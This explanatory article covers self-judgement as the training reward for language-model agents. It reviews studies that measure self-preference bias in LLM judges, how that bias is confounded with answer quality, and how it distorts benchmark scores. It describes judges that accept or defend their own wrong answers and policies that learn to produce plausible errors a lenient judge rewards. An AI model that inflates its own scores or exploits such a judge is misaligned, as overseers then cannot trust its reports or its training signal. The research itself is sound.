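# Self-judgement as the reward in training AI agents, and the risk of self-preference bias

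## How an agent's own judgement can serve as its reward

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps, for example by clicking through a website, running commands or editing files. Developers improve these agents largely by trial and error. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on external supervision, which is information about success from outside the model, such as a human's label, an answer key or a test that the finished program must pass. In self-judgement, the model being trained, or a copy of it, scores the attempts.

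A model can easily score its own work on almost any task. But it may score that work too generously, and training would then reinforce whatever earned the undeserved scores. Part of the concern is self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from others.

### The training loop

Suppose a user gives an agent the task of finding the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon and entering it in a spreadsheet. The policy is the language model being trained, which produces the agent's actions. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps and observations during the attempt. A judge, here another language model or the same one in a second role, reads the trajectory and gives a verdict, which a simple rule converts into a number, the reward. An update then adjusts the policy's weights. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of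 judges for agents that operate computers, used trajectories of up to 100 steps, each containing a screenshot, the agent's stated thought and its action. By default, the judges received the last five screenshots and the text of the run, then answered "success" or "fail".

In the standard account of reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment responds with a new state and a reward, and the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loop with a language model as the policy. A language model usually receives its reward only after the last word, so training commonly treats the whole answer as one action. *REAL* (2026) explains that the reward then weights the update, so training reinforces high-reward answers more strongly than low-reward ones. A penalty, whose strength is usually written β, keeps the policy close to a reference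 copy of itself.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to this penalised problem. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, the probability of every accepted answer rises by the same factor, exp(1/β), relative to every rejected one, whether or not the judge was right.

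Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, is one of two update methods that recur in this field. It needs no numerical reward. Given two answers to the same prompt, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a larger correction when the model currently ranks them the wrong way round. In a self-judging loop, the model replaces the human labellers who choose the preferred answer in the original method.

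The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The average replaces a second large network that would otherwise estimate the expected reward. If a judge gives a reward of 1 to two of eight answers and 0 to the rest, the average is 0.25. Dividing each answer's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation gives the accepted answers a weight of about +1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6.

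When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the weights are zero and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. A judge that accepts everything therefore does little direct harm under GRPO, though it wastes computation. A judge does more damage when it accepts some wrong answers and rejects other answers to the same question, because the policy then learns to produce the kind of wrong answer the judge accepts.

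### Forms of self-judgement, and where it acts

The most direct way to use an agent's judgement as its reward is to have it write a verdict or grade. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a simple version of this as a baseline. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba's open Qwen family, reads one answer at a time. The reward is 1 if it replies "Yes" and 0 otherwise. This kind of judge is called reference-free because it is given the question and the answer but no correct answer to compare with.

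The judge can be a frozen copy of the policy or the live model. The usual derivation of the update assumes that the reward does not depend on the policy's weights, which is true if the judge is frozen. If the live model judges, its standards can shift from round to round along with its answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) wanted the judge to change, because a judge that trains along with the policy might also improve with it.

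The reward can also come from agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and the answers that match the most common one earn the reward. Alternatively, the reward can come from the model's confidence, computed from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) as it wrote them. One variant averages the logarithms of these probabilities. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classes agreement and confidence together as "intrinsic" rewards and does not analyse general self-rewarding, where the model gives a written verdict. Both intrinsic rewards assume that answers the model gives consistently or confidently are more often right.

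Measuring agreement also requires answers that a program can compare, such as a final number, which tasks like booking a flight or rewriting a codebase don't provide. Written verdicts don't have this limit, so they are the natural choice for agents. Agreement and confidence favour the model's typical output by construction, but a written verdict could in principle go against it, so researchers studying bias have to measure whether it does.

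The consequences depend on what the judgement changes. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, separate the underlying model from the "harness" around it (memory, tools, workflows, stored skills), and both from the one-off revision of an output. Self-judgement can act on any of them:

- It can change the model's weights, as in the loop above, and a mistaken verdict then affects behaviour on later tasks that may look quite different.
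- It can choose among finished attempts: the model produces several, judges them and submits the favourite. The weights stay as they were, and the cost of a bad choice falls on that one task.
- It can edit stored skills or decide that a task is done. A skill is a written procedure that an agent stores and loads for later tasks, without any change to its weights. A faulty skill that passes its author's inspection stays in use until something removes it, and a mistaken "done" ends the work while repair is still possible.

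### How to count a judge's errors

Take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and a judge that has to accept or reject each.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| All answers | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. The judge passes 70% of the answers although only 50% are right, and the difference of 20 percentage points is the judge-truth gap. In general:

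pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics questions in a format that suppressed its step-by-step reasoning, then judged its own answers. Before any self-training, it answered 21% of the questions correctly. As judge, it accepted about 96% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. Weighting these rates by the shares of right and wrong answers gives an overall pass rate of 72%.

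A poor judge can look good when most answers are right, because the same false-positive rate then affects the headline figure far less. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the checkers accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a false-positive rate above 75%. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a checker that approved everything would have been correct more than 90% of the time. The gap can also mislead, because one wrong acceptance and one wrong rejection cancel out in the pass rate, while a training algorithm still learns from both.

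Two different faults can produce a high false-positive rate. The judge may be unable to tell right from wrong, or it may be able to tell and still set the bar too low. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas, where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

sensitivity = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

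criterion = −½ × [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

A sensitivity of zero means that the verdicts carry no information, and a negative criterion means that the judge is lenient. The judge in the table has a sensitivity of 0.59 and a criterion of −0.55. A judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of incorrect ones, the limits of the ranges Jain and colleagues report, has a sensitivity of 1.08 and a criterion of −1.21. It discriminates better than the judge in the table but is much more lenient.

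Leniency is widespread among models that judge agents. Sun and colleagues compared 27 models' verdicts with human ones and found that the models wrongly accepted three runs for every one they wrongly rejected. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 11% of failed runs, while Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, accepted 54%. The judges mostly assessed other models' work, so the figures show a general leniency towards confident accounts of success, which self-preference isn't needed to explain.

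Measuring self-preference requires comparing how a model judges its own answers with how it judges other models' answers. Suppose a model accepts 60% of its own wrong answers. If it also accepts 60% of comparable wrong answers from other models, it is lenient but shows no self-preference. If it accepts 60% of right answers too, it is guessing. If it accepts only 40% of the other models' comparable wrong answers, the 20-point difference is self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses this comparison to define self-preference as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model.

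A judge that picks answers at random looks impartial, so studies need to check for guessing separately. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first required each judge to pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, and called those that failed "incompetent randomizers". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, checked whether each judge's scores varied enough to be meaningful, and two of the ten judges failed.

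In a pure self-training loop, the same model writes every candidate answer. If the judge gives them all the same bonus for being its own work, the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, and it cannot change which of two answers wins a DPO pair. The bonus affects training only if it is larger for some answers than for others, such as those in the model's most habitual style. The false-positive rate on the policy's own output is therefore the quantity to watch during training, whatever mixture of faults causes it.

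### The case for doing without external reward

The first argument for self-judgement is the cost of human labels. Sun and colleagues needed roughly 800 human hours to label 1,019 trajectories, with three annotators for each and senior reviewers for the disputed ones, and they estimated that training would require two orders of magnitude more. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for model judges to score 2,000 answers and estimated that human judges would cost $5,000 to $7,500. The problem is worse for long tasks, because an outcome label gives only one piece of feedback at the end of the run and, as *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out, labels for the steps in between are expensive.

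Taken alone, this argument supports using a model as the judge, but it doesn't explain why the judge should be the same model as the agent. A stronger outside judge would usually be better, but it can be too expensive. The best judge in *OSReward* cost about $100 for a single pass over the 1,019 trajectories, which rules it out for the millions of verdicts that a training run needs. Using a copy of a small policy as its judge is cheap by comparison. A laboratory training the strongest model available also has no stronger judge to use.

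Many tasks also lack an answer key. Programmers must write automatic checks for computer-use tasks one at a time, and many real requests have no outcome that a program could check. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, presents model judges as the option for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules.

The most ambitious argument for self-judgement concerns models that surpass their graders. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that a reward learned from human preferences may be capped at human performance, and that superhuman agents would need superhuman feedback. Another group, He and colleagues, also expects reliable human labels to become harder to obtain as models overtake experts. But they note that a compiler or a proof checker is also external, and does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. The argument therefore applies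 to human labels but not to all external supervision.

Self-judgement works only if the model's verdicts contain information that its answers do not already express. One reason to expect this is that checking an answer may be easier than producing it, as it clearly is when a program runs the check. Zhou disputes that this holds when a model only reads the answer. On this account, such a judge scores how plausible the answer looks, and a policy can learn to produce plausible errors.

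### Three questions to ask of any result

Reports of self-improving agents often conflate three separate questions: who gives the reward during training, who scores the final benchmark, and what outside information remains in the loop.

Yuan and colleagues used the model's own judgements as its reward, and their main result came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model compares answers. A gain there could reflect better answers or answers that a language model is more likely to rate highly. Zhou also let the model reward itself, but scored the outcome by exact match with correct solutions that the judge was not given. This ground-truth check, a test of correctness that neither judge nor policy can influence, can show when an apparent gain is false.

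*StraTA* (2026) trains agents in simulated households and web shops. The agent flags its own problematic steps, and these flags count toward its reward with a small weight, while most of the training signal comes from a reward for the outcome. The agent's flags agreed with those of an outside model, GPT-5.5, 72.6% of the time at the start and 90.1% after 50 training steps. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the flags could replace the outcome reward, because the method was not tested without that reward.

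The third question is the easiest to overlook. If a model has already been trained in the usual way on human comparisons, those labels still influence its judgements. Researchers may also use labelled examples to decide when to stop training or where to set a threshold. Jain and colleagues, for instance, got good results from a panel of 14 judges by rejecting any comment that at least four of them called invalid, but they needed human labels to choose that threshold.

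## Measuring self-preference and its effect on benchmark scores

Early studies found that model judges rated their own answers highly. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, cite two of them. Zheng and colleagues documented a "self-enhancement bias" in 2023, and Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that self-bias grew when models refined their own output. Those studies used models that are now old, and much of the later research concerns a flaw in how people measured the bias.

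### Why a simple score difference misleads

The obvious way to measure self-preference is to subtract:

naive self-preference = average score for the judge's own answers − average score for other models' answers

A model that writes better answers than its rivals will rate its own answers higher even if it judges fairly. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, compared with 50.0% from Llama and 54.5% from a panel of three other models. Llama's figure alone would suggest that Qwen mildly favoured itself, but by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated itself.

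Differences in answer quality can account for almost everything the naive measure of self-preference picks up. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. No judge saw its own text, so the study concerns favouritism towards a judge's family. The naive measure is the support a judge gave its own family's answers minus the support it gave other families' answers. These scores correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers. Qwen, the strongest, seemed heavily biased at 16 percentage points, and Yi, the weakest, seemed unbiased at −0.4.

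Their solution was to hold the answers fixed and change the judge:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges, for the same answers

On this measure Qwen and Yi both came out at 7.6 points, Gemma at 8.4 and Llama at 3.4.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to judges that read their own text. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without any label to show who had written them. First place counts as rank 1, so a positive value here means self-preference:

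answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

All eight current models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Naming the writers slightly weakened the effect, so it does not depend on telling the models who wrote each answer. The other judges could be wrong, though. If one model knows of a treatment that the other seven do not, it will correctly rank its own answer higher.

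### Comparing the judge with people and with panels

Human preferences offer a standard from outside the models. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. They borrowed a definition from research on fair classifiers, which requires a classifier to be equally good at recognising deserving cases in different groups. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's:

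bias = P(judge agrees with humans | humans preferred the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees with humans | humans preferred the other answer)

Of the eight models they tested, GPT-4 had the largest bias. Its verdicts were as follows:

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| Humans preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

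GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they did not, a bias of 0.520. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had the next-largest biases. The other models had biases relatively close to zero, and three of those were negative, meaning that the models underrated their own answers.

The same counts look much less alarming in a different calculation. Humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of these 2,238 comparisons, and GPT-4 preferred it in 89.9%. Its win rate was therefore only 2.3 points too high, because the 108 wins it gave away offset most of the 160 it wrongly claimed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives a formula that connects the two views:

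excess win rate = (1 − deserved win rate) × unearned credit − deserved win rate × unrecognised merit

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* defines unearned credit as the rate at which a judge picks its own answer when that answer should lose, and unrecognised merit as the rate at which it rejects its own answer when that answer should win. For GPT-4, these rates were 57.6% and 5.5%. The 57.6% rate comes from a small group of comparisons, and the error in the overall score for the same judge was 2.3 points.

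The 0.520 figure may also overstate GPT-4's favouritism. Any judge disagrees with people more often about close calls. People preferred GPT-4's answers about seven times as often as its rivals', so many of its wins were probably clear, while many of its losses may have been close.

People are expensive, so *Beyond the Surface* replaces them with a panel of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper calls the panel's combined verdict the gold judgement and defines a score named DBG, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

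DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning, and E is the average over all questions. DBG is calculated as the win rate that a judge gives itself minus the win rate that the panel gives it. This removes the quality confound as long as the panel's biases are small or cancel out. On 100 test questions, human annotators gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a 63% win rate over a smaller model from the same family, while the panel gave it 66%. The annotators and the panel agreed on 74% of the questions. A measured bias of two or three points is therefore too small to rely on.

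On AlpacaEval, larger models had much lower DBG scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.6 points and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.4. Among Qwen2.5-Instruct models, the score fell from 41.7 at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. Training a model to reason at length made no consistent difference. Of three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, the one without this training scored 2.6 and the two with it scored 4.8 and 0.6.

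The highest of these figures mostly reflects chance rather than self-preference. A judge that picks at random gives itself a 50% win rate, so if its answers are better only 8% of the time, its DBG is 42 points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reanalysed the released answers and found that the half-billion-parameter Qwen chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers just as often, so it was choosing at random.

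### Questions with known answers

Mathematics, factual questions and code allow a cleaner separation, because an answer key or a test settles which answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents. They used MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short programs). They presented every pair in both orders and counted conflicting choices as a tie. They then calculated three quantities, the last two only on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right:

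self-preference ratio = judge chose its own answer ÷ all comparisons

legitimate self-preference ratio = judge chose its own answer and it was right ÷ judge chose its own answer

harmful self-preference propensity = judge chose its own answer and it was wrong ÷ its own answer was wrong

More accurate models chose their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each benchmark, and these choices were mostly correct. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. When only one answer was right and it chose its own, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Across models, this last rate tended to rise with accuracy, clearly on MATH500 and MMLU and more weakly on MBPP+.

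Chen and colleagues found that when stronger models made mistakes, they were more likely to defend them, while *Beyond the Surface* found that larger models distorted their win rates less. Both can be true, because stronger models make fewer mistakes to defend. The overall distortion matters most to someone reading a leaderboard, but how often a model defends its mistakes is more worrying for someone training it on its own verdicts.

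### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good, so that a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval requests, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer both times:

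self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a designated answer when other models wrote both

Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three had a bias near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 13 models that passed the study's test of basic competence as judges, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured others by more than 8 points. The study found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

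Two features of the design make the individual figures less certain. First, the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin that defines an equal pair, so in some "equal" pairs one answer must have been better. Second, the classification matched that of human experts in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

The baseline also removes less of a judge's general preference for style or length than the researchers intended. It covers pairs of other models' answers, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so a preference for long answers raises the rate when the longer answer is designated and lowers it when the shorter one is. The baseline therefore mostly measures how often the judge makes the same choice when the order of the answers changes. A model that writes and prefers long answers will still appear to favour itself.

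### How much of the bias is ordinary error

A judge can choose its own wrong answer without favouritism. If it misunderstood a question when answering, it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and may then accept the same mistake from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controls for this by having the judge compare its own inferior answer with a better one from another model, then compare a third model's inferior answer with that same better one. The paper measures self-preference as how much more often the judge picks its own inferior answer than the third model's.

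The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by the two Chen groups, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. Ordinary error accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the earlier methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges were slightly harder on their own wrong answers than on others'. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries of CNN news stories 49.2% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries 17.8 percentage points more often.

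On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges still had a significant excess after the control. Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more than it chose comparable wrong answers from others, and Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 19.3 points. The control also changed which judges appeared most biased. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower uncorrected rates, at 25.8%, but the highest excess, at 10.3 points. Larger models generally retained more bias, in line with what Chen and colleagues found on questions the judge had got wrong.

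Two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways, and one mistake may be easier to spot. To account for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer. The results were consistent, though less precise. Small samples are a bigger problem. Strong models make few mistakes, so the MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-72B, an excess of 20 points, is based on about 20 questions.

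The control changes the explanation for the judge's errors but not their number. The explanation matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding who wrote an answer can't help if the judge can't work out the correct answer.

### A test with no detectable self-preference

Guey and Bougault looked for self-preference in a different situation, where a model decides whether to accept a correction to its own work. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or avoiding commas. After a model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, the researchers found a small edit that, according to IFEval's official checker, fixed the fault and broke no other instruction. They asked the model that wrote the draft whether to accept the edit, in the same conversation, and asked a model from another family in a new conversation. They told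 neither model that the edit had passed a check.

self-preference gap = share of good edits that the author rejected − share that the fresh model rejected

Across 85 drafts from four model families, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. With a gap of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), the author models showed no more attachment to their drafts than the fresh models did, and perhaps less. An earlier round with 27 drafts found a gap of zero. When author models rejected an edit, they nearly always objected to a flaw in it, and they simply preferred the original in only one of 39 cases.

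The design has an advantage over most of the studies above, because a program decided which edits were good and the author models had actually written the drafts. Its weakness is the comparison group, because the fresh models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, while the author models' rates were between 13.7% and 17.5% in all four families. The gap therefore depends heavily on how strict the fresh models happened to be, and the confidence interval does not fully reflect this. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They also used only mid-tier models, since frontier models break too few of IFEval's instructions.

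### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because their judges compared different things. In the editing test, the model chose whether to accept an edit, and both versions kept almost all of the author's wording, so a preference for familiar text could have little effect. In most of the other studies, the judge compared whole answers by different writers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, provide evidence that this difference matters. A rubric is a list of separate criteria that an answer either meets or fails. On IFEval, they found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked one answer against a rubric. For the rubrics they calculated a ratio:

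self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own output ÷ average false-positive rate on output from unrelated model families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. This makes Guey and Bougault's null result less surprising, since self-preference on this benchmark is small even when measured by a method that can detect it elsewhere.

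On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests, the same method gave much larger ratios: 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. An objective criterion doesn't prevent bias if the judge cannot easily check it. These criteria are as objective as IFEval's, because a program either passes a test or fails it, but the judges had to predict the result by reading the code, which is much harder than looking for commas.

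The figure of 20.2 may overstate GPT-5's self-preference. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so it rarely approved other models' failures, and dividing by such a small rate can produce a very large ratio. Its own failures were also all on problems it could not solve, while the other models' failures included many on problems it could. Pombal and colleagues partly addressed this difference in difficulty by grouping programs by how hard the 12 judges found them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias. But difficulty averaged over 12 judges may not match what GPT-5 finds hard. A stricter test would match failures question by question, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* does.

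A model's self-preference also seems to vary between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs, but on LiveCodeBench it was more lenient towards its own failures than towards those of unrelated models. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's bias measured in one study carries over to another task.

Overall, the evidence suggests that judges often approve their own mistakes, mostly through ordinary error. Beyond this error, a smaller preference for their own work remains in many settings, particularly when judges compare whole answers or cannot easily check them.

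### From single verdicts to points and ranks

Suppose models A and B take a 100-question test, and A also judges the answers without an answer key. B gets slightly more questions right. A accepts 95% of right answers from either model, but it accepts 40% of its own wrong answers and only 30% of B's.

| | Model A (also the judge) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 62 |
| Right answers accepted | 57.0 | 58.9 |
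| Wrong answers accepted | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| Reported score | 73.0 | 70.3 |

A now leads by 2.7 points, although B should lead by 2. If the judge had accepted 30% of wrong answers from both models, A would have scored 69.0 and B would have stayed ahead. Leniency alone would have inflated both scores and narrowed the gap from 2 points to 1.3, but it would not have changed the order. Self-preference did that by adding 4 points to A's score:

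points added = share of the model's answers that are wrong × (false-positive rate on its own wrong answers − false-positive rate on others')

If the judge also favors its own right answers, the formula needs a similar term for them. A strong model's bias can be severe and still have little effect on its total score, because the model makes few errors. A model that gets 95% of questions right and accepts its own errors 30 percentage points too often gains 1.5 points, while one that gets 50% right and accepts its errors 10 percentage points too often gains 5.

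Even 1.5 points can matter near the top of a leaderboard, where models are close together. Awuni and colleagues found that the average family preference in their study, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0. The median gap was 1.09 points. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, since they didn't re-score the leaderboard. In their own data, though, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the pairwise results, compared with a panel that represented the four families equally.

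A judge that ranks its own answer higher must rank others lower. Ansari and colleagues measured an average bias of 1.22 places among eight models, which is enough for a model to overtake a neighbour when that model is the only judge.

### Distortion in rubric-based benchmarks

Pombal and colleagues measured the effect on a real benchmark, HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can check most of these criteria, so the researchers used a majority vote of five large models as the reference. For every judge and every model, they took the difference between the judge's score and the reference score. They then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models, so that general leniency would not count as favouritism. Part of the result, in points on a 100-point scale, was:

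| Judge | Score of GPT-5 | Score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score of Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | +2.0 | −2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −12.5 | −6.9 | +10.9 |

GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points relative to its treatment of the average model. The effect on how two models rank against each other depends on the difference in how much the judge overrates each one. With GPT-5 as the judge, its position relative to Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 2.6 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5's relative position barely changed, improving by 0.3 points if anything. A developer who switched between these two judges would see the gap between the models move by a little over 2 points, with no change in either model's answers.

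Gemma 3 4B seems to be by far the most biased of the three, but part of its bonus has another explanation. Several unrelated judges, including two Llama models and two Qwen models, also overrated it by between 3 and 5 points. Weak judges miss both the faults of poor answers and the merits of good ones, so they tend to push scores together, which helps weak models even when the judge is unrelated to them. GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain this way, because most of the other judges underrated it. However, the reference is a vote among models, and GPT-5 may have been right on some criteria where it disagreed with the majority. The vote could also hide some bias, since it included a relative of every model in the study.

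Llama 4 Maverick, however, was almost neutral towards itself, and Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1 points. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that deduct points for a fault, and on those about communication or when to refer a patient to emergency care. It was weaker on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

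## Why a model favours its own output

Researchers have proposed four explanations for self-preference. A model acting as judge may favour text it finds predictable, recognise its own output, share a style or training data with the model that wrote the text, or make the same mistakes as that model. Several explanations can be true at once, but they have different consequences for a model that trains on its own judgements.

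### Preference for predictable text

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. It can also assign probabilities to the tokens of a finished text, whoever wrote it. Perplexity summarises how unpredictable the model finds that text:

perplexity = exp(−average logarithm of the token probabilities)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model's own text usually has lower perplexity for it than other text does, because the model wrote it by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability. A general preference for low perplexity would therefore look like self-preference. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a short answer, the perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had faced 2.8 equally likely options at each step. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is 5.6.

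Wataoka and colleagues tested this idea on six open models, using the same Chatbot Arena conversations as in their study of bias. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared, for each group, how often the judge and the human raters chose the first answer in a pair. Four of the six models (two Vicuna models, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated out the pairs that contained the judge's own answer. At similar differences in perplexity, these four models chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, so authorship seemed to have no additional effect.

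GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias in the study, is missing from this analysis because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. The oasst-pythia model fits the theory poorly. It favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than others' were, yet it slightly underrated its own answers. The researchers also measured perplexity but did not vary it, so predictable answers may have had something else in common that the judge favoured, such as a conventional style or a familiar subject.

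If familiarity explains self-preference, the bias should disappear among texts of similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues tested this by sorting the outputs that each of nine open judges assessed into quarters by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, the self-preference ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, where 1 means no bias, but 1.48 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. Familiarity could therefore account for the small bias on the first two benchmarks, but apparently not for all of the bias on code. The estimates for the other quarters are too imprecise to help, with one confidence interval for code running from 0 to 44.

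Chae and colleagues tested models without having them write anything. They asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to pick the 20 most useful sentences for a single story from a pool of 200 ready-made ones describing story events, settings, characters and styles. Each model did this 30 times. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made each one.

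Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score. The average advantage was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied.

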